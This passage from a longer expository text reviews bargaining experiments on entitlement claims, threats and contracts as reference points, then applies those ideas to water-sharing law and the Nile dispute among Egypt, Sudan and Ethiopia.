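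The link with outright failure is less certain. The seven pairs who failed to agree had differed by 4.8 points on average, compared with 2 for the successful pairs, but with so few failures the difference could easily be due to chance. Opening offers were clearly further apart in the pairs who failed, at 27.6 points compared with 13.7.

If we count these failures as zero, winners received 50.9 percent of the budget on average and losers 33.2 percent. Winners therefore did barely better on average than they would have with an immediate equal split, and losers did much worse. We cannot blame the claims for all of the failures, because earlier bargaining experiments had similar failure rates.

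One possible cause of such disagreements is *self-serving bias*, the tendency to shift one's view of what is fair in one's own favour without noticing. In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues studied how far this bias leads to impasse. Gächter and Riedl borrowed their question about a neutral arbitrator and their method of asking some people before they know which side they are on. Another 22 pairs answered the question before taking the quiz. The table compares them with the original pairs.

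| | Asked after the quiz | Asked before the quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Fair share for the winner, according to winners | 64.0% | 61.8% |
| Fair share for the winner, according to losers | 61.6% | 62.3% |
| Winner's average share in agreements | 60.5% | 62.3% |
| Pairs who failed to agree | 7 of 44 | 5 of 22 |

Even among participants who knew their role, the bias was small (about 2.4 percentage points) and only weakly significant. A clear ranking and a stated pay policy may have limited it. Asking participants before they knew their role removed the difference but did not make agreement easier. This does not show that bias is harmless, because everyone learned their role before the bargaining began and could have changed their mind by then.

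Answers given before the quiz also did not predict how people bargained, whereas answers given afterwards predicted it well. Gächter and Riedl suggest that people commit to a view of fairness once they know their position. The later answers may also partly reflect what people already planned to ask for.

There is stronger evidence that inflated views of one's own merit cause impasse. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* compares pairs who took an easy quiz, which encourages people to overrate themselves, with pairs who took a hard one. After the easy quiz, 15 percent of negotiations failed, compared with 4 percent after the hard one. Pairs who took the easy quiz also disagreed more about what they were entitled to. When there was little money to divide, their failure rate rose to 28 percent. When there was plenty, every pair agreed, and most split the money equally.

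People are most likely to fight over claims when the shortage is severe and the claims rest on merit, because each side can overrate its own. A and B face a severe shortage, but their claims rest on recorded promises, which leave less room for overconfidence than an argument about whose work deserves more.

### Bargaining power and the pull of equality

In these experiments, both sides had the same bargaining power. Other experiments change what each side gets if talks fail, known as the disagreement payoff. When two people divide a fixed sum of money, Nash's solution and the other standard solutions predict that each extra pound in one person's disagreement payoff raises that person's settlement by 50 pence and lowers the other's by the same amount.

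Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, found a much weaker response. They drew the disagreement payoffs at random, between 5 and 45 percent of the total. In one version, the two people each made a single demand at the same time. In the other, they could exchange offers freely until time ran out. An extra pound of disagreement payoff moved the settlement by about 20 pence in the first version and 30 pence in the second, which was roughly 40 and 60 percent of the predicted amounts.

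Suppose one person would get 40 percent of the money if bargaining failed, and the other would get 10 percent. Theory predicts that they will settle on 65 and 35. When bargainers can exchange offers freely, the experimental estimates imply about 59 and 41. Risk aversion cannot explain the gap, but a simple model in which people also care about the other side's payoff can.

If the same estimate applied to A's threat to disable B's machine, A would gain about 12 hours instead of 20. But nobody in the experiment had caused anyone else's low payoff. People might resist a deliberate threat more strongly than bad luck, or give in more readily because they fear what comes next.

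People may not fully exploit a strong bargaining position because they know they got it by luck. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, therefore had 176 participants in Aberdeen earn their disagreement payoffs before bargaining over £10. Participants earned 15 pence for each string of letters they converted into numbers, and some secretly had an easier version of the task. In about a quarter of cases, one person had earned more than £5, so an equal split would have left that person worse off than no agreement.

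When an equal split was still better for both sides than failing to agree, people again responded less than predicted to the payoffs from failure, even though they had earned their positions. They responded more when an equal split would have left one side worse off than failure. In that case, if they could exchange offers freely, the response was about as large as the theory predicts. For example, if failure paid one person £6 and the other £1, the theory predicts a settlement of £7.50 and £2.50.

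The norm of equal division therefore limits the effect of power only while both sides prefer an equal split to no agreement. A norm of honouring promises may have the same weakness, even if both sides sincerely accept each other's claims.

Small stakes could also make people generous, since a few more pounds may not be worth an unpleasant argument. In the 2013 experiment, moderate changes in the stakes made no difference. This makes it less likely that small stakes explain the laboratory result, but it is weak evidence about negotiations in which a firm or a country could lose its livelihood.

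### A claim combined with the last word

Bolton and Karagözoğlu studied claims and power together, with 86 pairs of students in Pennsylvania. As in Gächter and Riedl's experiment, a quiz picked the better performer in an imaginary firm, which had previously divided its salary budget 75 to 25. The budget was now smaller, and the two had to agree on a new division. The pairs bargained under one of three procedures:

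- Both sides could exchange offers and messages for ten minutes.
- They could do the same, but the better performer could at any time make a final offer, which the other had to accept or reject.
- The better performer made a single final offer, and there was no discussion.

If people cared only about money, the power to make a final offer would be worth almost the whole budget, because the other side would accept any positive amount. In practice, better performers gained from this power, but most settlements stayed between the equal split and the old 75–25 division. Views of fairness and opening offers followed the old division, while people were more likely to concede afterwards if their opponent could make a final offer.

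A recognised claim therefore seems to have limited how far power could move the settlement, but it may also have made that power easier to use. Better performers did best when they could make only a final offer, and the other side rejected fewer offers than in typical experiments of this kind, where the proposer has no claim to a larger share. That procedure also removed all discussion, so we cannot tell how much of the difference came from the final offer and how much from the lack of discussion.

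Bolton and Karagözoğlu explain the results by modifying the preferences they assume the parties have. In their model, the old division and the equal split shape what each side expects the other to accept as fair, and they apply Nash's solution to the adjusted payoffs. If this is right, claims affect real bargaining by changing how people value the outcomes in S. An agent without such preferences might not respond to a claim at all unless someone had designed it to.

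The experiment always gave the final offer to the person with the larger claim, so it did not test the harder case for a system based on entitlements, in which the person with the weaker claim has more power.

### Paying someone not to take

*Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2015) comes closest to that case. One participant, the owner, held a token worth 30 units, or €3. A second participant could take it. Before deciding whether to do so, the second participant could name a price for leaving it alone, which the owner could only accept or refuse. This is close to a pure threat, because the token was worth nothing to the second participant.

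In a comparison group, the person to whom the token was worthless started with a secure right to it and could offer to sell it to the other. In a third group, the token belonged to the person who valued it, but the experimenters destroyed it unless the two made a deal. The table gives the results for 36 pairs in each group.

| Situation | Average price asked | Pairs who made a deal |
|---|---|---|
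| Selling a token with a secure right to it | 21.0 | 28 |
| Promising not to take the owner's token | 20.0 | 28 |
| Preventing the token's destruction | 19.0 | 29 |

(In the last row, the price is the average for offers that left the token with its owner, and one of the 29 deals transferred it to the other person.)

Threatening to take the token was therefore about as profitable as owning it. Bar-Gill and Engel stress the encouraging implication that a contract can secure a good even where property law does not protect it. But the result is discouraging about threats, because the owner had to give up about two thirds of the token's value to keep it. With 36 pairs in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in prices, but not a strong reluctance to profit from taking.

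These owners had received their tokens by chance, so Bar-Gill and Engel repeated the experiment with owners who had earned the token by counting digits in ten tables. They also tried calling the taking "stealing". Neither change alone noticeably lowered the price takers asked. With both, takers asked for 17.9 units on average, which was significantly less than the 20.8 asked by sellers who had earned a secure right to their token, but still about 60 percent of the token's value.

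The design favoured the taker, who could make the only offer and had explicit permission to take. That permission may matter a great deal. In a 1985 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer, which Anbarci and Feltovich describe, people exploited a strong position only if they had earned it and the instructions made clear that exploiting it was acceptable, and the instructions had the larger effect. Gächter and Riedl's participants respected a claim that the experimenters endorsed, and Bar-Gill and Engel's used a threat that the experimenters allowed, so neither experiment shows what people would do if they had to decide for themselves which claims and threats were legitimate.

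Bar-Gill and Engel's takers also received their power without having to invest in it. In *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus*, Clarke and Sopher (2017) let participants decide how much to produce and how much to spend on protection before they bargained. Participants knew that one side would get everything if bargaining broke down. Most spent more on preparing for a breakdown than the theory predicts, but many then compromised even when fighting would have earned them more. As in the model of guns and land, a rule that honours claims would have to be in place before the parties start to prepare.

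## Experiments on contracts as reference points

In most of the laboratory experiments so far, people earned their claims in a quiz or a task, whereas firms and employees more often get theirs from a contract they signed earlier. Economists usually assume that such a contract affects later bargaining only through the disagreement point. Hart and Moore (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, proposed that it also shapes what each side feels entitled to, and that people who get less than that put less into the deal.

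### Aggrievement and shading

In Hart and Moore's theory, the parties sign a contract when they still have many possible partners and carry it out when they can deal only with each other. For example, a family planning a wedding can choose among many caterers six months ahead, but a week before, neither the family nor the caterer can easily find a replacement.

A court can enforce only part of what the parties to a contract want from each other. It can check whether a caterer served food, but not whether the cake was good or the hosts were friendly to the staff. Hart and Moore assume that people hardly mind making this extra effort, so they make it when they feel well treated. When they don't, they withhold some of it, which is called shading.

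Each party feels entitled to the best outcome the contract allows, but to nothing outside the contract. Its aggrievement, *a*, is the difference between the payoff from that best outcome and the payoff it gets. An aggrieved party then shades until the other side has lost θ × *a*, where θ is a number between 0 and 1. The final payoffs are

U_buyer = u_buyer − θ × a_seller

U_seller = u_seller − θ × a_buyer

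where u is a party's payoff before any shading. Unlike a loss-averse party in Shalev's model, an aggrieved party gets rid of its resentment by passing the loss to the other side.

Suppose a buyer values a good at 100 and the seller can make it for nothing. Without a contract, they could trade at any price from 0 to 100, so the buyer feels entitled to a price of 0 and the seller to a price of 100. If they settle on 60, the buyer's aggrievement is 60 and the seller's is 40. With θ = 0.2, shading destroys 20 units of value. Any other price in this range destroys the same amount, because each one-unit increase in price reduces the seller's aggrievement by one and raises the buyer's by one. Paying the seller not to shade fails for the same reason.

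The parties can avoid this loss by fixing the price in advance. The contract then allows only one outcome, and each side gets what it expected. Hart and Moore argue that a price agreed early seems fair because competition helped to set it. If the market price is 30, the seller can see that no other seller gets more, and the buyer can see that nobody will sell for less. Hart and Moore consider legal enforcement less important, and much of their analysis would also apply to a non-binding agreement.

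### Rigid and flexible contracts

A fixed price can prevent trade when circumstances change. In one of Hart and Moore's examples, the parties sign a contract before they know the buyer's value or the seller's cost. Both learn these numbers later, but a court cannot verify them, and either side can refuse to trade. The table shows the total gain from trade, after shading, under three contracts.

| Buyer's value and seller's cost | Price fixed at 9 | Price fixed at 10 | Any price from 9 to 10 |
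|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 0 | 9 | 0 (no trade) | 9 |
| 20 and 10 | 0 (no trade) | 10 | 10 |
| 20 and 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 − θ |

The flexible contract always allows trade. In the first two cases, only one price in its range is acceptable to both sides, so there is nothing to argue about. In the third case, every price from 9 to 10 is acceptable. The buyer feels entitled to 9 and the seller to 10, and their combined aggrievement is 1.

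If θ is 1 and the three cases are equally likely, the flexible contract yields 12.7 on average and the better fixed price yields 10. But if the third case occurs 90 percent of the time and the others 5 percent each, the flexible contract yields 18.05 and a fixed price of 10 yields 18.5. The flexible contract therefore yields more only if the parties are likely enough to need the flexibility.

The theory also implies that a vague promise can cause more resentment than an exact one. A customer promised between 80 and 120 hours of machine time would feel entitled to 120 and resent getting 100, but would be satisfied with 100 if promised exactly that.

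Hart and Moore acknowledged that their assumptions were strong and that no existing experiment supported them precisely. They also noted that people can get a sense of entitlement from sources other than the contract, such as what others receive in similar deals. If that sense of entitlement would conflict with the contract, the parties may do better to put off signing one.

### The first test

Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), also titled *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested the theory in an experiment with students in Zurich. In each of 15 rounds, the students traded in groups of two buyers and two sellers. Each buyer wanted one unit of a product and each seller could supply two, so the sellers had to compete. A unit had an 80 percent chance of costing the seller 20 and a 20 percent chance of costing 80, but nobody knew the cost until after the contract was in place.

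Each buyer first chose a type of contract:

- Under a rigid contract, an auction between the sellers fixed the price somewhere from 35 to 75. If the cost turned out to be high, there was no trade and each side got 10.
- Under a flexible contract, the auction fixed only the minimum price. After learning the cost, the buyer chose a price between that minimum and 140, and had to pay at least 95 if the cost was high.

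The seller then chose the quality. The product was worth 140 to the buyer at normal quality and 100 at low quality. Low quality cost the seller 5 units more, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it. If all sellers behaved this way, buyers could always pay the lowest possible price and would earn 93 on average from flexible contracts and 86 from rigid ones.

| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
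|---|---|---|
| Average price when the cost was low | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Normal quality when the cost was low | 94% | 75% |
| Normal quality when the cost was high | No trade | 70% |
| Buyers' average profit | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Sellers' average profit | 18.1 | 27.2 |

Sellers earned more under flexible contracts but shaded more often by supplying low quality. When a buyer with a flexible contract paid only 35, about 60 percent of sellers supplied normal quality. The buyer had to pay at least 75 to get normal quality as reliably as under a rigid contract. Even buyers who chose the most profitable prices would have earned only 73.2 on average from flexible contracts. The ranking of the two contract types depends on the experiment's parameters, and flexible contracts would have done better if high costs had been more common.

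A dislike of inequality can't explain this pattern, because the gains were more unequal under rigid contracts. What else the buyer could have done seems to matter. Fehr and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment in which one person proposed a division of ten points and the other could reject it, leaving both with nothing. In that experiment, 44 percent of responders rejected an offer of two points when the proposer could have offered an equal split, compared with 18 percent when two points was the only possible offer.

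The strongest evidence for Hart and Moore comes from a second version of the Zurich experiment, which lowered the maximum price in flexible contracts from 140 to 95. Removing high prices that buyers had rarely paid made sellers more content with low ones. When the cost was high, buyers now had to pay exactly 95, slightly less than the earlier average of 98.4, but the share of sellers who supplied normal quality rose from 70 to 95 percent. When the cost was low, buyers also paid less than before, and the share rose from 75 to 81 percent.

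The sellers did not all behave as the theory predicts. Of the 68 in the main version, 24 shaded only under flexible contracts and 17 shaded at least once under a rigid one. The other 27 never shaded, which is also what simple self-interest predicts. And since most sellers supplied normal quality at prices around 50, few can have felt strongly entitled to 140. Fehr and colleagues therefore allow each seller to hope for any price within the contract's range. In their version, a seller shades if the price is below

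hoped-for price − 5/θ

where 5 is the cost of shading. A seller who hoped for 60 and has θ = 0.5 would shade at any price below 50.

### Resentment of the contract itself

Buyers who picked a rigid contract also hurt the seller, yet the Zurich sellers rarely punished them for it. Fehr and colleagues concluded that competition makes a contract's terms seem legitimate, so people mainly resent what happens within the contract. Erlei and Reinhold (2012), in *To Choose or Not to Choose*, found this distinction artificial. They repeated the experiment with 80 students at Clausthal University of Technology, but in half the sessions the experimenters assigned the contract type instead of letting the buyers choose. The table shows how often sellers shaded when the cost was low.

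| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich, buyers chose the contract | 6% | 25% |
| Clausthal, buyers chose the contract | 32% | 33% |
| Clausthal, experimenters assigned the contract | 15% | 22% |

When the buyers chose the contract, the advantage of rigid contracts almost disappeared. Erlei and Reinhold suggest two reasons why sellers shaded more in these sessions. Sellers may have reciprocated by punishing buyers who chose the contract that paid sellers less. Choosing a flexible contract may also have signalled generosity, which raised the seller's hopes and made a low price more disappointing. In a questionnaire, sellers said they would need about 20 units above the minimum price not to shade if the buyer had chosen the flexible contract, but only 11 if the experimenters had assigned it.

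Sellers' resentment therefore depends partly on who chose the contract, a factor Hart and Moore's theory leaves out. The theory still explains some of the shading. After adjusting for the higher prices buyers paid under flexible contracts, Erlei and Reinhold found that flexibility itself increased shading, though somewhat less than reciprocity or signalling did.

It is harder to say why the Clausthal sellers shaded so much more than those in Zurich. Over three quarters of the Clausthal students were studying business or industrial engineering, while the Zurich experiment excluded economists and psychologists. The Clausthal buyers were also not told which type of contract had been more profitable for others. With only 20 sellers in each version, a few vengeful ones could have made a noticeable difference.

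Hippel and Hoeppner (2021), in *Contracts as reference points*, repeated two versions of the Zurich experiment and again found more shading under flexible contracts than under rigid ones. The basic result therefore seems real, but its size varies between experiments.

### Renegotiating a contract

These experiments measured how well people carried out a deal, but did not let the two sides negotiate a new one. In *Reference Points in Renegotiations*, Bartling and Schmidt (2012) studied how an old contract affects new bargaining. Their main difficulty was separating the contract's effect as a reference point from its effect on what each side gets if talks fail.

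In an experiment in Munich, a seller offered to deliver a good on Wednesday at a certain price, and the buyer accepted or refused. The good was worth 100 to the buyer on the right day and 50 on any other. After signing, the two learned which day was right. If it was not Wednesday, the seller could ask for a mark-up in return for changing the day. If the buyer refused, the original contract stood and the good arrived on the wrong day.

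Other pairs bargained without having signed a contract, each with the same disagreement payoffs and possible gains as a pair that had signed one. For example, suppose a pair had agreed on a price of 64, and delivery on Wednesday cost the seller 20. If the new talks failed, the seller would get 44 and the buyer would lose 14. The experimenters assigned the same payoffs to a matching pair without a contract. Nash's solution, or any other that uses only S and d, must therefore give both pairs the same settlement.

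In practice, sellers without a contract asked for an average mark-up of 27.0, close to an equal split of the 50 units that the buyer gained from the right day. Sellers with a contract asked for 14.9, which is 45 percent less. Buyers with a contract also rejected a larger share of the mark-ups of 25 or less (10 of 171, compared with 1 of 77 without a contract).

Some sellers seem to have felt obliged to keep to the agreed price. With a contract, 57 of 276 changed the day without asking for more money, compared with 25 of 276 without one. In 54 of those 57 cases, delivery on the new day cost the seller no more than delivery on Wednesday. But loss aversion could also explain much of the result if sellers expected buyers to treat any increase over the agreed price as a loss.

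The comparison has some weaknesses. Sellers with a contract chose a mark-up, while sellers without one named a new total price, which may have made the increase less obvious to them. Each version also had only three groups that did not interact with one another, which leaves few independent observations. The greediest sellers might also have dropped out of the contract version, because buyers had rejected 12 percent of the original offers. However, when Bartling and Schmidt removed the highest 12 percent of mark-ups from the version without contracts, the average there was still 24.3.

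The result gives some support to the use of entitlements. The sellers were in a strong position because they could leave the buyer with delivery on the wrong day. The earlier agreement did not weaken that position, but it nearly halved what they asked for. Some evidence also comes from a field experiment in India, cited by Bartling and Schmidt, in which pen wholesalers often refused to renegotiate a price when the other side tried to take advantage of them.

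### Competition or consent

Hart and Moore expected a contract to be a stronger reference point if the parties agreed on it under competition. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder first tested this in a 2009 follow-up, *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition*. It replaced the auction with prices that a computer drew at random from the earlier auction results, so the average price hardly changed. Under rigid contracts, the share of sellers who supplied normal quality fell from 94 to 67 percent. Buyers no longer earned more from rigid contracts (68.8) than from flexible ones (71.2), and they chose rigid contracts in only 18 percent of cases.

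In this follow-up, buyers saw the price before they chose the type of contract, so a buyer who chose a rigid contract knowingly held the seller to a low price. In 2011, Fehr and colleagues ran another version in which buyers chose before they saw the price, and normal quality fell only to 84 percent. Much of the resentment in 2009 may therefore have been about the buyer's choice, as Erlei and Reinhold's results suggest. In their replication, Hippel and Hoeppner found no clear effect of removing competition.

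Bartling and Schmidt point out a more basic problem with the 2009 comparison. Having the computer set the price removed both the auction and the sellers' chance to agree to the terms, so either change could have caused the increase in shading.

In Bartling and Schmidt's main experiment, the seller was the only possible supplier, but the buyer could refuse the contract. The contract had a large effect on later bargaining, so this effect does not require competition. In another version, two sellers competed to offer the original contract, which reduced the average starting price from 64.3 to 24.8. When the day had to change, the winning sellers asked for a mark-up of about 35, trying to recover roughly half of what the buyers had saved. Matching sellers without a contract asked for 40. The contract therefore reduced mark-ups by about 12 percent with competition, compared with 45 percent without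 competition. The difference between these two effects was not significant after adjusting for the lower starting prices, but Bartling and Schmidt found no sign that competition strengthened the contract's effect.

The two research teams measured different behaviour, so their results don't directly contradict each other. A seller may supply good quality at a competitive price and still ask for more when the terms reopen. Consent still seems a better explanation than competition for why people respect a contract's terms, but none of these experiments tested the consent explanation directly, for example by comparing a price that both sides accepted with an identical price imposed on them.

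If consent is what matters, these results offer only limited support for treating the promises in the machine-time case as reference points, because B never agreed to A's promise. B might still respect it if both agents had accepted the provider's system of recording promises when they signed up.

### Informal agreements

The parties might avoid the problems of flexible contracts by telling each other how they plan to use the flexibility. In Hart and Moore's example, the buyer could promise to pay 10 if the seller's cost is high and 9 otherwise. The seller should then have no reason to resent a price of 9 when the cost is low. Hart and Moore agree that this can work for obvious events, such as rain on the day of a wedding. They are more doubtful when the event is a matter of judgement. A seller may come to believe that their skill made the deal possible and deserves a reward. Since the contract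 allows the buyer to pay 10, a payment of 9 will then seem ungenerous, whatever the buyer said beforehand.

Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2015), in *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?*, tested informal promises about price. According to Bartling and Schmidt's account of an earlier version, buyers with flexible contracts could make non-binding announcements of what they intended to pay at each level of cost. The announcements brought the two sides' expectations closer and reduced shading, but flexible contracts still led to more shading than rigid ones. The same was true when buyers could change a fixed price without the seller's consent.

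Bartling and Schmidt also describe a 2012 experiment by Jordi Brandts, Gary Charness and Matthew Ellman, in which buyers and sellers could freely discuss how they would use a flexible contract. Flexible contracts were much more efficient than rigid ones, and participants chose them considerably more often. One possible reason for the different results is that sellers in a discussion can question a plan or agree to it, instead of only hearing it announced.

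## Past use against equitable shares in international rivers

In Bartling and Schmidt's experiment, sellers who had already agreed on a price asked for less when they renegotiated. States that share a river also appeal to old agreements, but some of these states never signed them, and the states disagree about what gives a state a claim to water.

### Four grounds for a claim

An upstream state could claim *absolute sovereignty*, the right to use all the water crossing its territory and owe its neighbours none. Lawyers call this the Harmon Doctrine. *The Helsinki Rules* (1966), a restatement of the law by the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, reports in its commentary that virtually every state that had spoken on the doctrine had rejected it. Even during a heated dispute with Bolivia over the Lauca River, Chile, the upstream state, accepted that Bolivia had certain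 rights to the water.

A state that makes a claim from *historical use* asserts a right to keep receiving the volume of water it has relied on for decades, whoever controls the source.

The UN Watercourses Convention (1997) is built on two further principles. Article 5 requires states to use a shared river "in an equitable and reasonable manner", and Article 7 requires them to "take all appropriate measures to prevent the causing of significant harm" to other states. Article 6 lists factors for judging whether a use is equitable and reasonable, including the population that depends on the river, "existing and potential uses", and whether a state has alternatives.

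These two principles can conflict. If a downstream country uses nearly all of a river's flow for irrigation and an upstream country starts to take a modest share, the new use may be equitable and still do significant harm. Article 7 requires the state that causes such harm to try to eliminate or reduce it, with due regard for Articles 5 and 6, and to discuss compensation where appropriate, but it does not forbid the harm outright. Downstream states can therefore cite Article 7 and upstream states Article 5, both with some justification.

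Under Article 6 of the convention, the weight of each factor depends on its importance compared with the others. This leaves room for judgement, so two governments can accept the whole convention and still claim shares that differ by billions of cubic metres. In bargaining theory terms, they agree that there is a claims point but disagree about where it is.

### Existing use in the Helsinki Rules

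The Helsinki Rules, which preceded the convention by three decades, deal with existing use in more detail. They allow a reasonable existing use to continue unless other factors outweigh it. The drafters rejected a permanent right for the first user, because a state that moved quickly enough could then take a whole river. They also rejected giving existing use no weight, because no state would then risk money on a dam that it might soon have to stop using.

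In one of the drafters' examples, downstream state A has long irrigated by flooding its fields, and upstream state B wants to store water for hydroelectric power. A could irrigate more efficiently, has groundwater and can buy some food elsewhere. B could get power from other sources, but at a higher cost. The drafters concluded that A might have to change how it uses the water. B might help pay for modern irrigation. If no compromise were possible and irrigation had to give way, B would probably have to partly compensate A for the loss of its past use.

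The rules also do not reserve water for a state that might need it later. The drafters admitted that this could hurt countries that develop late, but thought it wasteful to let usable water run into the sea. When a late developer is ready to use the water, the whole question of fair shares reopens.

The drafters warned that permanent rights for first users would probably lead to a "use race". To stop a state from starting construction merely to gain protection, they counted a use as existing only once it was operating, and only for the water it actually took. Its protection then dates back to the start of construction, if the state did not let the work drag on. A new use is not protected to the extent that it conflicts with a reasonable use already in operation.

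These safeguards can reveal that a dam is only half built, but not that a government built a real irrigation scheme earlier or larger than it needed.

### How Egypt and Sudan divided the Nile

Egypt's claim rests largely on two agreements. One is a 1929 exchange of notes with Britain, which then ruled much of the upper basin. A clause in Britain's official text, FCDO (1929), barred irrigation or power works on the Nile or its branches that would harm Egypt's interests, unless Egypt agreed beforehand. The clause covered Sudan and other territories under British administration. Ethiopia was independent and was not a party to the agreement.

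FAO's *Agreement between the Republic of the Sudan and the United Arab Republic* (1959) gives the full text of the second agreement, between newly independent Sudan and Egypt, which was then part of the United Arab Republic. Egypt wanted to build the Aswan High Dam, which would store floodwater from year to year but also submerge Sudanese land. The two governments took the river's average yield as 84 billion cubic metres a year and subtracted 10 billion for losses from the reservoir. From the remaining 74 billion they first set aside what each country was already using, 48 billion for Egypt and 4 billion for Sudan, as "acquired rights", which left 22 billion to divide.

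Brookings' *The Limits of the New Nile Agreement* dates the volumes of 48 and 4 billion cubic metres to 1929, but the 1959 agreement describes them as the amounts Egypt and Sudan were using when they signed it.

The acquired rights fit Gupta and Livne's idea of a reference outcome because they left water unused and both sides agreed to improve on them. The table compares the final division with some alternatives, in billions of cubic metres a year.

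| Way of dividing 74 billion | Egypt | Sudan |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to existing use | 68.3 | 5.7 |
| Existing use plus half of the new water each | 59 | 15 |
| The 1959 agreement | 55.5 | 18.5 |
| Equal halves | 37 | 37 |

Existing use set a minimum for both countries, but it did not determine how they divided the rest. Sudan received 14.5 of the 22 billion, and its share rose from 8 percent of the water in use to 25 percent of the water allocated. Without an agreement, both countries would have gone on using the river, and with existing use as the disagreement point, Gupta and Livne's solution gives Egypt 59 and Sudan 15. If failure to agree had meant no water for either country, the same solution would give 54 and 20, which is close to the actual result.

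Sudan may have done better than that because it needed the water to develop, or because Egypt could hardly flood Sudanese territory without its consent. The text supports either explanation. Egypt also paid 15 million Egyptian pounds for the property that the reservoir would submerge.

### The states that did not sign

The allocations and the expected losses add up to exactly 84 billion, so Egypt and Sudan left nothing for the countries where the river rises. They knew those countries claimed a share, and they agreed to consider such claims together and deduct any amount they accepted equally from their own allocations.

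Ethiopia had protested that nobody consulted it, according to allAfrica's *135 Years of Disputes Over the Nile* (2026), and it still calls the agreement null and void as a limit on its use. The countries that were British colonies in 1929 have a different complaint. An essay on Ethiopanorama (2015) questions whether they should be bound by treaties that colonial governments made on their behalf, and argues that those treaties no longer reflect their interests. In *The 1959 agreement “For the Full Utilization of the Nile Waters”*, Deribe considers the 1959 agreement the crux of the dispute because two downstream countries set out to use the river fully without the countries that supply its water.

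The best argument for past use is reliance. Ncube (2026) reports in *Ethiopia's New Blue Nile Dams Rattle Egypt* that Egypt gets 98 percent of its fresh water from the Nile. Its farms, towns and food supply have grown up around a certain flow, and the people who depend on it did not choose the terms of a colonial treaty. A sudden reduction would hurt them far more than the same volume of water would have helped them before they relied on it. The Helsinki Rules protect existing uses for a similar reason, since countries build canals and reservoirs to last for decades.

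To upstream countries, the same history looks like a reward for building first. Egypt could expand its irrigation while Britain held back works in the upper basin. If past use creates a right, the countries that were held back lose a second time. Their needs are also growing. The *Nile Basin Case Study* describes Ethiopia's population as growing even faster than Egypt's, which will require more food and water for farming.

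Neither argument refutes the other, because they concern different questions. Reliance is a reason not to cut off water suddenly or without compensation, but a much weaker reason to treat 55.5 billion cubic metres as Egypt's permanent share, particularly since Egypt's acquired right in 1959 was only 48 billion.

### The Cooperative Framework Agreement

The basin states tried to replace the old agreements with a common one. According to the Nile Basin Initiative (2026), the states' joint organisation, work on it began in 1997, and the long-term aim was to find a way to allocate water equitably. Ministers adopted a text in Kinshasa in May 2009, although Egypt and Sudan had reservations about Article 14(b).

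For that article, the upstream states accepted a duty not to significantly affect another state's water security. Egypt and Sudan wanted the duty to cover current uses and rights as well. This addition would have turned a general promise into protection for the 1959 volumes. According to the summary of the Nile Basin Initiative's *Cooperative Framework Agreement*, the negotiators moved the unresolved part to an annex and gave a future Nile River Basin Commission six months from its creation to settle it.

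Postponing the question did not win over Egypt and Sudan, which froze their participation in the Initiative when the treaty opened for signature in May 2010. That June, Global Issues' *Upstream States Challenge Egypt Over Nile Waters* (2010) quoted the view that nobody could limit Egypt's use of the river because international law protected that use. Taken literally, this claim is as absolute as the Harmon Doctrine, but it favors the downstream state instead of the upstream one.

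The treaty entered into force on 13 October 2024, after South Sudan joined, according to UNEP's *Nile River Basin Cooperative Framework*. Egypt and Sudan remain outside it, and it sets no water volumes. In August 2026, Ethiopia's water minister blamed Egyptian and Sudanese opposition for delays in setting up the Commission, according to Ranked News (2026). Two months later, Egypt's irrigation minister, Hany Sewilam, told a conference in Cairo that every basin state except Ethiopia was willing to amend the treaty, as Vetogate's *سويلم* (2026) reported.

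### The Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam

Meanwhile, Ethiopia began building the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile in 2011 and inaugurated it in September 2025. allAfrica's *Long After Ethiopia Completes GERD, Egypt, Sudan Invoke Nile Water Rights* (2026) gives the dam's generating capacity as about 5,150 megawatts and its reservoir's capacity as about 74 billion cubic metres. The reservoir's capacity happens to equal the combined annual allocations of Egypt and Sudan.

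A hydroelectric dam returns most of the water it uses, so Ethiopia argues that its dam does not deprive anyone. Mariam (2026), in *Egypt Singing the Same Old Song of Ethiopian 'Unilateralism,' Again!*, an opinion piece for Ethiopia's state news agency, exaggerates in claiming that the dam does not consume a single drop. Filling a reservoir holds water back, and some of it evaporates, a loss that Egypt and Sudan themselves allowed for at Aswan. But the main conflict is about timing. In a long drought, Ethiopia may want to keep water behind the dam when Egypt and Sudan most need it, and the two downstream countries want a binding agreement on how Ethiopia will operate the dam during such droughts.

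In their 2015 Declaration of Principles, the three states promised to use shared water equitably and reasonably. The Stimson Center warned that continued collaboration would depend on putting the declaration's broad language into practice. A decade later, the states still have no operating agreement. Africa Intelligence's *Trump envoy offers new mediation on Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam* (2026) reports that a joint technical committee, the United States, the United Nations and the African Union all failed to resolve the dispute during 15 years of talks.

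The positions hardened again in late 2026:

- In October, Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, ruled out accepting any fait accompli that compromised its water security, while Ethiopia called for more cooperation, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Calls for Hydro-Diplomacy On Shared Rivers* (2026).
- On 2 November, Egypt and Sudan reaffirmed their full entitlements under the 1959 agreement. As Egypt Independent's *Egypt-Sudan sign agreement to defend water security* (2026) reports, they also rejected any role for other basin states in the dispute over the dam.
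- At the end of the month, Egypt's foreign minister, Badr Abdelatty, disclosed that Ethiopia had rejected a Somali mediation proposal. It reportedly included commercial access to a port on Somalia's coast, according to allAfrica's *Egypt Reveals Somalia's Failed Mediation Effort in Dispute With Ethiopia* (2026).

Somalia's offer would have enlarged the feasible set by adding something landlocked Ethiopia wants. Egypt insists that the dam and access to the sea are separate issues.

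Abdelatty has also said that Egypt reserves the right to self-defence if Ethiopia harms its water supply. A claim that only one side accepts can therefore lead to threats instead of replacing them. The side that accepts the claim may see a threat as legitimate defence of a right, while the other side sees coercion.

### Treating a river as an estate

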